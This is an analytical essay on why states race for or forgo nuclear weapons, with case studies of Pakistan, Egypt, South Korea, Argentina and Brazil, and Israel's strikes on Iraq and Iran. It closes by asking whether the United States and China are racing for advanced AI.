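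The theory does less to explain why some well-placed states never became interested in nuclear weapons. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans looked for an explanation in how leaders saw their nation relative to its main rival, which he judged from their speeches. Leaders differed on whether the rival was an enemy with opposed interests or more like a competitor in a sport, and on whether their own nation was at least the rival's equal or naturally weaker. In Hymans's account, the leaders most likely to want a bomb fear an enemy and are proud of their own nation, while those who are afraid but not proud tend to look for a protector.

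Hymans thinks few leaders combine fear of an enemy with strong national pride, which would explain why so few capable states built nuclear weapons. His argument is hard to test on a large scale because it requires a close reading of each leader. It has one advantage over explanations that infer leaders' motives from the fact that they built the bomb, because researchers can use speeches the leaders gave before making that decision.

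In Sagan's domestic model, the motive comes from laboratories, armed services and party politics, and a foreign threat may serve mainly as an argument for something people already wanted. Solingen offers a different domestic explanation in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), where she argues that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb because sanctions would ruin their economic plans, while leaders who rely on protected industries and nationalism have less to lose. Singh and Way's finding about economic integration fits this, though it could also mean that states cut themselves off from trade after they choose the bomb. In Sagan's norms model, a bomb can also stand for modernity in one period and for lawlessness in another.

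### American pressure on friends and enemies

Several of these explanations leave out how hard other states worked to stop new programmes. The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that keeping other countries, including friendly ones, from getting the bomb was a central aim of American policy from early in the nuclear age. The United States offered allies protection and threatened to withdraw it. It also negotiated treaties, restricted exports, imposed sanctions and considered attacks.

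Bell et al. (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, attribute the success of these policies to agreement between Democrats and Republicans, the legitimacy that other countries saw in American aims, and American military, economic and nuclear-industrial power. Agreement between the parties made American promises and threats more credible, because other governments expected the next president to keep them.

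The Soviet Union helped limit proliferation because it did not want nuclear weapons in Eastern Europe or West Germany. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, treats proliferation as a market in which some states sell nuclear technology, others want to buy it, and great powers try to block the sales. India's 1974 test persuaded the main exporters to coordinate. They drew up a list of items that would require inspections and, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed on guidelines for sensitive sales. Gheorghe thinks the conditions that let great powers block sales may be eroding. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) also expresses doubt that past success will last.

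An ally may go without a bomb because it trusts its protector and so no longer fears its rival, or because it still fears its rival but expects to lose its protector if it builds one. Protection has removed the cause of racing in the first case but only blocked the response in the second. Counting non-nuclear allies doesn't show which case applies, and the answer affects what would happen if the protector left.

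### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the states that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to pass on the technology and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for help with civilian nuclear energy.

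Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was at first "more signal than barrier". Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all initially stayed out. Almost every state has since joined, and Robichaud counts 191 signatories.

Jo and Gartzke found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation worldwide. The first result is hard to interpret because, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, a state that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining.

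A non-proliferation treaty can appear to prevent weapons programmes even when it has no effect, if most of the states that join don't want a bomb anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 states have no interest in a bomb and all join. Of the other 20, five join and 15 don't, and 40% of each group start a programme. Two of the 85 members (about 2%) then have programmes, compared with six of the 15 non-members (40%). The rate is 17 times higher among non-members, even though joining changed no state's decision.

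There is still good reason to think the treaty had some effect. Even states that would prefer mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt, need some way of knowing that their rivals are holding back. Robichaud argues that by joining both the treaty and a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone (the first covered Latin America in 1967), neighbours could show each other that they were not seeking weapons and avoid a race that neither wanted. Such a treaty can be useful without penalties if its members would prefer to hold back and cheating is likely to be discovered.

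The inspections were weakest at detecting secret programmes. Members declared which materials and facilities the IAEA should inspect. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted it.

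The rules also let a member enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, so it can come very close to a bomb without violating them. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, citing a threat from the United States, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

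## Five answers to a rival's nuclear programme

Governments have responded to dangerous rivals in very different ways. Pakistan built a bomb because of India. Egypt did not build one, although Israel had one, and South Korea gave up a weapons programme because the United States insisted. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Israel bombed nuclear plants in Iraq and Iran.

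### Pakistan and India

India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. The Indian government sought a security guarantee from the nuclear powers, did not get one it trusted, and let its scientists study an underground explosion. It tested a device in May 1974, nearly ten years after China, and was slow to make usable weapons afterwards. Sagan used India as his main example of domestic causes of nuclear programmes. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was unpopular in early 1974 and decided on the test with a few advisers and scientists, hardly consulting the armed forces. Fear of China may explain why India wanted the option of a bomb, but India did not race to build one.

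Pakistan's main enemy was India. During their 1965 war, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would "eat grass, even go hungry" to get their own. The News' *Story of Pakistan's bomb* says he also warned President Ayub Khan about India's nuclear work but got little response. The war damaged Pakistan's trust in its allies. According to Quwa (2018), a defence news site, the United States blocked military aid and spare parts, though most Pakistani equipment was American.

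In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan again, and East Pakistan, home to more than half the country's people, became Bangladesh. In *Eating Grass* (2012), Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, treats this defeat as the trigger for the weapons programme, after a "reluctant phase" in the 1950s and 1960s. Bhutto took power in the month of the defeat, and in January 1972 he gathered Pakistan's scientists in Multan and asked for a bomb within three years.

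Some accounts date the Pakistani programme to 1974 instead, after India's test, and ThePrint considers the evidence ambiguous. If it began in 1972, the date Nuclear Weapon Archive also gives, Pakistan committed itself to a bomb before India had tested a nuclear device. Bhutto would have known that India could build a bomb, but he had just seen India's conventional army split his country in two. ThePrint suggests he feared India might do it again, with insurgency looming in Balochistan.

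The Indian test made the matter more urgent for Pakistan. The next day, Dawn reports, Bhutto said that Pakistan would not give in to nuclear blackmail, and repeated his vow about eating grass. That year Pakistan also proposed at the United Nations that South Asia become a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which India opposed. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch firm involved in uranium enrichment, returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs. Pakistan missed Bhutto's deadline by more than ten years, but it was racing by most standards, because it accepted American sanctions and a heavy cost to keep going.

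By May 1998, when India tested again, Pakistan already had the means to retaliate. President Clinton urged Pakistan not to respond and offered aid. Pakistan tested anyway, 17 days after India, according to South Asia Times' *From Atoms for Peace to Nuclear Deterrence*. The tests probably did more to satisfy Pakistani voters and convince India that Pakistan could retaliate than to improve its weapons.

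### Egypt's decision to go without

Israel began its nuclear programme in the 1950s, with French help, because its leaders feared that larger Arab armies might one day destroy the country. When its secret reactor at Dimona became public in December 1960, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that if Israel got nuclear weapons, "we would secure atomic weapons at any cost". The National Interest's *Egypt Can't Make Up Its Mind about Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that Egypt then tried to buy a reactor suited to making plutonium.

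Egypt never put much effort behind Nasser's promise. It reportedly asked the Soviet Union, China and India for weapons or help, and proposed a shared Arab programme, but NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Overview* finds no clear commitment by Egypt's leaders to building a bomb at home. In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt in six days and took the Sinai peninsula. Israel had also built its first nuclear weapons by about then. Egypt was in a worse position than Pakistan would be in 1972, having lost a war and territory to a rival with a bomb, yet it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

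Cost was part of the reason. JTA's *Egypt has shown no inclination to enter nuclear race*, a press report from the time, says that Cairo considered the estimated $400 million for a weapons programme prohibitive. Egypt spent its money on rebuilding its army with Soviet weapons, and in October 1973 that army crossed the Suez Canal and attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai. Egypt may have judged a nuclear reply unlikely because its aims were limited, but it would hardly have started the war if it had believed that the bomb let Israel dominate it.

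Chemical weapons were another substitute. Egypt had used them in Yemen in the 1960s, and NTI reports that it still refuses to join the treaty banning them, in protest at Israel's nuclear weapons. Egypt also tried persuasion. JTA's *After decades of silence nuclear issue bursts forth* reports that President Anwar Sadat repeatedly raised Israel's nuclear weapons with its leaders when he visited Jerusalem in 1977. The 1979 peace treaty returned the Sinai to Egypt and removed the most likely cause of another war.

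Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, largely so it could buy power reactors, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. It soon shelved the reactors but kept the commitment, even after Iraq, Iran and Syria secretly looked for ways to make weapons. In 1995, according to the Washington Institute, Egypt suggested that it would oppose an indefinite extension of the treaty unless Israel joined. Israel did not join, and the members extended the treaty anyway.

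### South Korea and its protector

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, more than thirty years before North Korea tested a bomb. He feared the North's army and the loss of American protection. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided his residence, and days later the North captured an American spy ship. The United States negotiated for a year to get the crew back. In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*, cites research that identifies the withdrawal as a major catalyst for the programme. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, give more weight to Nixon's approach to China in 1971, which he made without consulting Seoul.

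Park approved work on a warhead in December 1974. According to a later CIA account, about fifty people worked on it, quarrelled and made little progress, and nobody had studied in writing whether South Korea would be better off with nuclear weapons. Washington worried more about a plan to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to matter. An American official replied that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type, and the ambassador conceded that this was "devastating".

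The United States could press South Korea in several ways. In a White House memorandum, Lodal and Elliott proposed telling Seoul that the plant could endanger a pending loan for its second American-built reactor. Canada made a reactor sale conditional on South Korea joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in April 1975. France was willing to lose the contract if its company received compensation. American officials also warned that the programme threatened the alliance. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December.

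The United States also gave Park some reassurance. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border, it sent warships and daily B-52 flights, a stronger response than he had expected. *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers* argues that Park had been willing to stop in return for concessions and delayed to get more. If so, the programme was partly a way to bargain with an ally. But when President Carter ordered more troop withdrawals in January 1977, South Korean scientists looked for work that would preserve the option of building a bomb, and the missile project resumed that September.

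South Korea now has a nuclear-armed enemy. In a Gallup Korea poll of August 2026, reported by iNews24, 65% of respondents favoured getting nuclear weapons and 30% were opposed. Yet 70% thought their armed forces were stronger than the North's, and only 39% thought the North might start a war. Doubts about the United States may matter more than fear of the North. That month American and South Korean forces finished an annual exercise that President Trump had ordered sharply reduced, according to Newtalk, and a Pew survey found South Koreans' opinion of the United States at its lowest in more than two decades, The Star reported.

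People closer to the decision are more cautious. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) describes a CSIS survey of officials, legislators, academics and executives in which 75% of the South Koreans opposed their country acquiring nuclear weapons or were unsure. The researchers thought a Japanese bomb might change these respondents' minds more than a cut in American troops would.

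President Lee Jae Myung's government has sought nuclear technology short of a bomb. In November 2025 the United States agreed to back South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, which would carry conventional weapons, and a path towards civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing. Either enrichment or reprocessing would shorten the time South Korea needed to build a bomb. Ji (2026) reports in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* that the talks have effectively stalled since early June because of delays in South Korean investment. Lee denied on 29 November that the country must choose between the alliance and more autonomy. If Seoul did choose a bomb, it would probably face American pressure again, since 71% of Americans opposed the idea in a poll reported in Yonhap's *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

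### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Under military rule, Argentina and Brazil each built secret enrichment plants closed to foreign inspectors, and both stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's armed forces also dug a deep shaft that looked suitable for a nuclear test. By 1985 both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, who began joint nuclear talks and then toured each other's enrichment plants.

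In July 1991 the two governments banned nuclear explosives on their territory and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country declares its nuclear material to the agency, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. The IAEA joined the arrangement that December. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

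But Argentina and Brazil had probably not been very afraid of each other. They had last fought each other in the early 1850s. They settled their main quarrel, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while generals still governed both. Each government told the other before it publicly announced that it could enrich uranium. Brazil supplied Argentina with patrol aircraft during the Falklands War of 1982. Both countries wanted nuclear programmes in large part for prestige and for independence from the foreign suppliers who kept refusing to sell them technology.

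The agreement is therefore good evidence that neighbours can keep a mild suspicion from growing into an arms race, and that they may accept inspections from each other before they accept a treaty they resent. It is much weaker evidence about whether inspections would satisfy India and Pakistan.

### Israel attacks Iraq and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make bombs and then use them on Israel. Israel had already tried to persuade France to drop the project, and saboteurs, probably Israeli, had damaged parts of the reactor before France could ship them.

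*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, found that Iraq was interested in a bomb before the attack but had no real weapons programme, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium. This route was harder and Iraq managed the programme badly, but within ten years the country was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said that the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000. His later claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable, so these figures may be too, but like Braut-Hegghammer's evidence they indicate that the programme expanded after the attack.

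The attack did buy Israel time, and Saddam might have started a weapons programme eventually even without it. His invasion of Kuwait stopped him in the end, because it led to the 1991 Gulf War and to inspections that dismantled the programme. Israel could not have planned on that. Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, so an attack doesn't always provoke a larger effort.

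Iran, also an enemy of Iraq, revived its nuclear programme in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq used chemical weapons on Iranian troops. American intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped organised work on a bomb in 2003, the year the United States overthrew Saddam. Iran kept enriching uranium, accepted tight limits in a 2015 agreement, and exceeded them after President Trump left the agreement in 2018. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. In March, the American intelligence chief had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel's government thought it too dangerous to rely on that, and attacked on 13 June, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. The fighting lasted 12 days, and the United States joined in on Israel's side.

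The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran still had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Iran declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the inspectors as saying they do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

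A second war began on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks, but that it remained committed to allowing them once conditions permitted. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the programme. Iran can surely enrich less uranium than it could in early 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether its leaders now want a bomb more, and the attacks have made it much harder to find out.

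### A similar fear and different decisions

In most of these cases the rival had no bomb when the government made its choice:

| Decision | Rival | Rival's first nuclear weapon or test |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan decides to build, 1972 | India | 1974 |
| Egypt signs the NPT, 1968 | Israel | About 1967 |
| South Korea suspends its programme, 1976 | North Korea | 2006 |
| Argentina and Brazil create ABACC, 1991 | Each other | Never |
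| Israel bombs Osirak, 1981 | Iraq | Never |
| Israel bombs Iran, 2025 | Iran | None known |

Governments mostly reacted to the nuclear weapons a rival might have later, as the Allies did in 1942. Only Egypt faced a rival that already had nuclear weapons, and Egypt did not build any.

Governments that feared a rival's nuclear programme have variously matched it, abstained, relied on an ally's protection, reached an agreement with the rival, or attacked. None left clear evidence that it expected a rival to dominate the world, but several feared for their country's survival, which should be motive enough to build nuclear weapons. Egypt is the strongest evidence against the view that such fear is enough to cause an arms race, because its president publicly promised to match Israel and its government then chose not to. Poverty alone can't explain why Pakistan built a bomb and Egypt didn't, since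 Pakistan was poor too.

A good objection to using Egypt and South Korea in this way is that both may have held back only because other protection was available, and that a state without any would have had to build a bomb. This is largely right for South Korea. The CIA concluded in 1978 that Seoul's future nuclear decisions would depend most on how much it trusted the American commitment and how close it thought the North Korean threat was. Park's government had wanted a bomb when it trusted Washington less, so its restraint is better evidence of what a strong ally can prevent than of what a frightened state would choose by itself.

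The objection fits Egypt less well. JTA reported that Cairo was relying on the great powers' protection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 1968 that meant little more than a promise to seek action by the UN Security Council, where any of them could veto it. Egypt also had Soviet weapons and advisers, though Sadat sent most of the advisers home in 1972. Pakistan's formal alliances with the United States were arguably a better guarantee on paper, but it built a bomb because its leaders had stopped believing in them. Egypt also recovered its lost territory by other means, first with a limited war and then with a peace treaty, whereas Pakistan had no prospect of recovering Bangladesh and still had a much larger neighbour.

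The objection does not refute the narrower claim that a state which fears for its survival, and trusts nobody else to protect it, will try to match its rival if it can. Pakistan fits that claim well, and so does Israel's original decision to build a bomb. But once a state has built a bomb, it is easy to conclude that it must have distrusted its protectors, so the claim needs evidence of distrust from before the decision. Pakistan's experience in 1965 provides that evidence.

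## What separates the nuclear races from the cases of restraint

Taiwan had at least as much reason as Pakistan to want a bomb. China claimed the island, had repeatedly threatened it, and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. According to Monteiro and Debs, Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, asked President Johnson to attack the Chinese programme, without success. Taiwan started its own programme around 1967 and gave it up ten years later under American pressure. This table sets Taiwan beside the main nuclear cases:

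| State and date | Advantage feared | Was the fear accurate? | Alternatives | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–45 | A German atomic monopoly | No | Better intelligence, sabotage | Raced |
| Germany, 1941–42 | Little; the army thought no bomb would come in time | It was right about the war in Europe | Laboratory research | Did not race |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | American pressure backed by a monopoly | Partly; the arsenal was tiny | International control | Raced |
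| United States, 1950 | A hydrogen bomb only Moscow had | Moscow was working on one, but it would not have been decisive | More fission bombs, a test ban | Raced |
| United States, 1957–61 | A Soviet missile strike on its bombers | No | A smaller force, waiting for photographs | Raced, and kept building afterwards |
| Soviet Union, after 1962 | Another defeat like Cuba | American superiority was real | A small deterrent | Built up to parity and beyond |
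| Both superpowers, 1972 | A shield against retaliation | Not with the defences of the time | More warheads, decoys | Limited shields, raced in multiple warheads |
| Soviet Union, 1983–87 | An American shield in space | No | Cheap countermeasures | Did not race to match it |
| India, 1964–74 | China's bomb | The bomb was real | A foreign guarantee, which it could not get | Moved slowly |
| China, 1969–85 | A Soviet attack | The threats were real, but no attack came | Better relations with Washington | Kept a small force |
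| China, since 2020 | Probably losing its ability to retaliate | Uncertain | Fewer, better-hidden missiles; talks | Expanded quickly |
| Pakistan, from 1972 | Another defeat by India, then an Indian bomb | India tested in 1974 | Allies it no longer trusted | Raced |
| Egypt, 1960–68 | An Israeli bomb | Yes | Soviet arms, diplomacy | Did not build |
| South Korea, 1970s | North Korea, without American protection | Some troops left, but the alliance survived | The alliance | Started, then stopped |
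| Taiwan, 1967–77 | Chinese nuclear threats or attack | The bomb was real, but no attack came | The American alliance | Started, then stopped |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1985–91 | At most, a neighbour's bomb | No | Mutual inspection | Inspected each other |
| Israel, 1981 and 2025 | An Iraqi or Iranian bomb | Disputed | Diplomacy, inspections | Attacked |

The accuracy of a government's fear does not explain whether it raced. The United States raced twice out of fear of German and Soviet weapons that did not exist, while Egypt was right about Israel's bomb but did not build its own.

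### The three versions of the claim

Fear of a rival's advantage is not enough to cause an arms race. Egypt lost a war and the Sinai to nuclear-armed Israel and did not build a bomb. China kept a small arsenal after the Soviet threats of 1969, although for decades it had the material for a much larger one. Neither government seems to have feared that its rival would dominate the world. The 1972 treaty on missile defences is a closer test of Aschenbrenner's claim, because Washington and Moscow each feared the other's defences and still agreed to limit them.

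A defender of the claim could fairly answer that Egypt was too poor to race and that the superpowers already had enough missiles to feel safe. But then racing also depends on money and on the state of the arsenal, so fear alone doesn't explain it.

A state can race without fearing that a rival will dominate the world, as Pakistan did because it feared India, its larger neighbour. It is harder to show that a state can race without any serious fear. The American missile build-up comes closest, because it continued, partly for domestic reasons, after satellites had disproved the missile gap. But fear had started the build-up, and worry about future Soviet production may have helped sustain it.

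States that wanted the bomb for reasons other than fear of a rival often moved slowly. Domestic politics contributed a good deal to India's 1974 test, and India was slow to turn its device into usable weapons. Romania began secret weapons research in 1985, although Monteiro and Debs could not identify an enemy it was meant for. The dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had put his wife in charge, and the programme separated only 100 milligrams of plutonium, when a crude bomb needs several kilograms. Prestige and domestic interests can clearly start a nuclear programme, but there is weaker evidence that they can start a race.

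Researchers who study arms races in general also have trouble separating the effects of foreign threats from those of domestic politics. Buzan and Herring (1998), in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, consider both a model in which rivals react to each other and one in which domestic institutions drive the build-up. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) similarly attributes proliferation to several causes, and says that most studies neglect the officials and institutions that can block a programme. Foreign threats and domestic lobbies often both push a state to arm, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

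Much of the statistical work is about the effects of arms races. Earlier studies looked only at disputes that had already broken out, so they could not detect a race that had prevented one. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) avoided this problem by identifying races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 independently of any dispute. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. This finding gives reason to doubt that racing usually deters a rival, but it does not explain why states race.

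*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) is one of the first statistical tests of what causes arms races. It starts from the objection that a threat alone cannot explain a race, because both rivals would save money by settling their dispute beforehand. They may fail to settle because neither knows how strong or determined the other is, and building weapons is a costly way to find out. The data fit this explanation, since races were most likely when the stakes were high and uncertainty was great, as in territorial rivalries or soon after a new leader took office. The study covers conventional weapons, but it supports the view that fear makes racing more likely and that other conditions matter too.

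The best nuclear evidence for that view comes from changes within a single country, since its size and culture stay roughly the same. Stalin turned a small project into a crash programme after Hiroshima. Australia gave up a nuclear weapons programme in 1961 and began another in 1967, after China's test convinced the Australian government that Beijing might use nuclear threats to dominate the region. Fear seems to have revived the programme, but Australia stopped again in 1972 without building a bomb.

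### Conditions that favour racing or restraint

Beliefs about a rival's progress explain much of why the United States committed to a full-scale bomb program in 1942 and Germany did not. Stalin waited until after Hiroshima to do the same, which suggests that a government must also believe the weapon will matter.

A state also needs the capacity to compete. Monteiro and Debs compare each country with its adversaries on an index of national power. For the ten programmes that produced a bomb, the median country had 0.45 times the power of its adversaries. For the 18 that did not, leaving out countries with no clear adversary, the median was 0.07 (own calculations). Yugoslavia had good reason to be afraid, since Stalin had tried to have its leader, Tito, assassinated and Soviet forces had assembled on its borders. But its ratio was only about 0.04, and it abandoned both of the nuclear programmes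 it started. The index is a crude guide, since it rates Egypt at more than four times Israel's power in the years before Israel defeated it in the Six-Day War.

A state that is confident it can retaliate can more safely wait before responding to a rival's weapons program. This confidence helped the superpowers agree to limit missile defenses in 1972, and it helped the Soviet Union avoid a race to match Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. But leaders differ over how much retaliation is enough. Mao and Deng were content with a few missiles that might not survive an attack, whereas Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb when he already had more than a hundred atomic bombs.

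A protector can prevent a race, as in South Korea, or allow a weaker state to finish one, as in North Korea. In Monteiro and Debs's data, eight of the 18 programmes with a nuclear-armed ally produced a bomb, compared with two of the ten without one, the American and Soviet programmes (own tally). Taiwan restarted its programme in 1987, after the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taipei and promised Beijing gradual cuts in arms sales to the island. Sweden, though officially neutral, had prepared to receive Western help against the Soviet Union, and it gave up its programme in 1969.

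The ability to check a rival's conduct supported restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later between Argentina and Brazil. The lack of that ability was one obstacle to agreement in 1946. But good information is not always enough to produce restraint, as the American build-up after 1961 shows.

Domestic groups that gain from a build-up seem to affect its size more than whether it starts. The American armed services and Soviet arms manufacturers pushed for more weapons than deterrence required, while China had no comparable lobby under Mao. Brazil's air force proposed a nuclear explosion for March 1985, just before a civilian president took office. President Figueiredo refused because he feared the reaction abroad and saw no benefit to Brazil's security. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Figueiredo's former navy minister, an admiral: "Building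 an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

These conditions do not explain Egypt's restraint very well. Like Pakistan, Egypt had no protector it could fully rely on and no way to inspect its rival's weapons. Conventional arms may have made the difference. In 1974 Bhutto said Pakistan would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it were satisfied with its conventional forces. He may have said this to get American weapons, since Pakistan's programme had probably begun two years earlier. But Egypt's Soviet-armed forces gave it an alternative to nuclear weapons that Pakistan lacked.

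### Objections to using the nuclear record

Those who think great powers must race can argue that small states' restraint is not evidence about what a superpower would do. Most of the states that held back, including Egypt, Taiwan and South Korea, were too weak to seek world dominance. Of the 18 programmes that produced no bomb, 13 belonged to countries with about a ninth of their adversaries' power or less (own tally). After 1945, only the United States and the Soviet Union could have sought dominance, and both built enormous arsenals.

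This is a good reason to give the smaller states less weight. But the contenders did not always race. Germany kept its uranium research small in 1942, the United States let its bomb programme decline after the war, and both superpowers made deep cuts in the early 1990s. The record still suggests that great powers are more likely to race than other states, although the American and Soviet build-ups were responses to each other and should hardly count as separate cases.

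Nuclear weapons stopped offering a decisive advantage fairly early. Once each superpower could retaliate, restraint carried little risk. The Soviet Union in 1945 is the best test of how a great power behaves when a rival might come to dominate it, and Stalin raced despite the great hardship this caused his own people. Someone who expects a new technology to be decisive could reasonably give that case more weight than all the later treaties.

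Governments act on what they believe, and Soviet leaders in the 1980s did not feel safe, yet they did not rush to copy Reagan's planned missile shield. Some smaller states faced a nuclear rival without any second strike to protect them, as Egypt did when Israel got the bomb. But the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and Egypt had other ways to defend itself. Later restraint therefore shows that states can live with a frightening rival if they have some other protection, but it does not show what they would do if they lost that protection.

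There are also too few cases, and they are not independent. China's bomb affected decisions in India, Taiwan and Australia, and India's bomb affected decisions in Pakistan. The United States was an adversary, an ally or an adversary's ally in 24 of the 27 foreign programmes for which Monteiro and Debs identify an adversary (own tally). A different American policy might have changed many outcomes at once.

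How a case is coded can also change the result. Monteiro and Debs date Iraq's programme from 1972, whereas Braut-Hegghammer found no real weapons programme before Israel's attack in 1981. If she is right, the attack may have helped to cause the programme Israel feared, rather than hitting one that already existed. Montgomery and Sagan add that statistical studies tend to leave out prestige and bureaucratic power. More fundamentally, Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, notes that the motives that turn two simultaneous build-ups into an arms race are hard to measure.

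People disagree about even the best-known cases. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces, disputes the common view that American actions drove the Cold War arms race. The institute (2026) also denies that the United States is racing Russia and China today, on the grounds that it has not modernised its strategic forces for decades. Hindsight makes the cases even harder to judge, as Sagan warned about the security model.

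A few interdependent cases can still refute the claim that fear is always enough to cause an arms race. The German army's assessment, Compton's warning and the American advisers' report on the hydrogen bomb also avoid hindsight, because they date from before anyone knew the outcome. The objection is much more serious for the claim that fear makes racing more likely. Fear does seem to have this effect, since several governments sped up when they became more afraid, but there are too few independent cases to say how large it is. Most proposed causes of proliferation did badly in the tests in Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), so a precise estimate for fear alone would deserve little trust.

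## Are the United States and China racing for advanced AI?

People use "AI race" for at least three kinds of competition. Companies compete for customers and investors. Governments support their AI industries, as they do their carmakers, because they want growth and jobs. And a state may race for a decisive advantage because it fears that a rival will get one first. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. But some of the apparent contest between the superpowers may be ordinary industrial policy, since officials talk about "winning" in either case.

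Judging by the American and Soviet nuclear programmes, if either government were racing for a decisive advantage in AI, it would probably be spending heavily, keeping its work secret, controlling its researchers and putting speed ahead of safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a racing state tries to slow its competitors down.

### What American officials say

The U.S.-China Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI came closest to Aschenbrenner's argument, but Congress has not created such a programme. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but it describes a broader goal. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could come second in that contest without the winner being able to dominate it.

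Some people who want the United States to compete harder find the plan too mild. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) complain that the plan lacks a geopolitical perspective and mentions China only twice. They also object that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 emphasised the economic side of the Chinese challenge. If fear of Chinese domination were driving American policy, one would expect to find it in these documents.

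The military strategy is more explicit. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a plan to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to Peter Quaranto's article for the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies. Under the strategy, his department is to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. That is racing, because it puts speed ahead of safety for fear of a rival. But it is mostly a race to put AI into the armed forces, and private companies build the most capable models.

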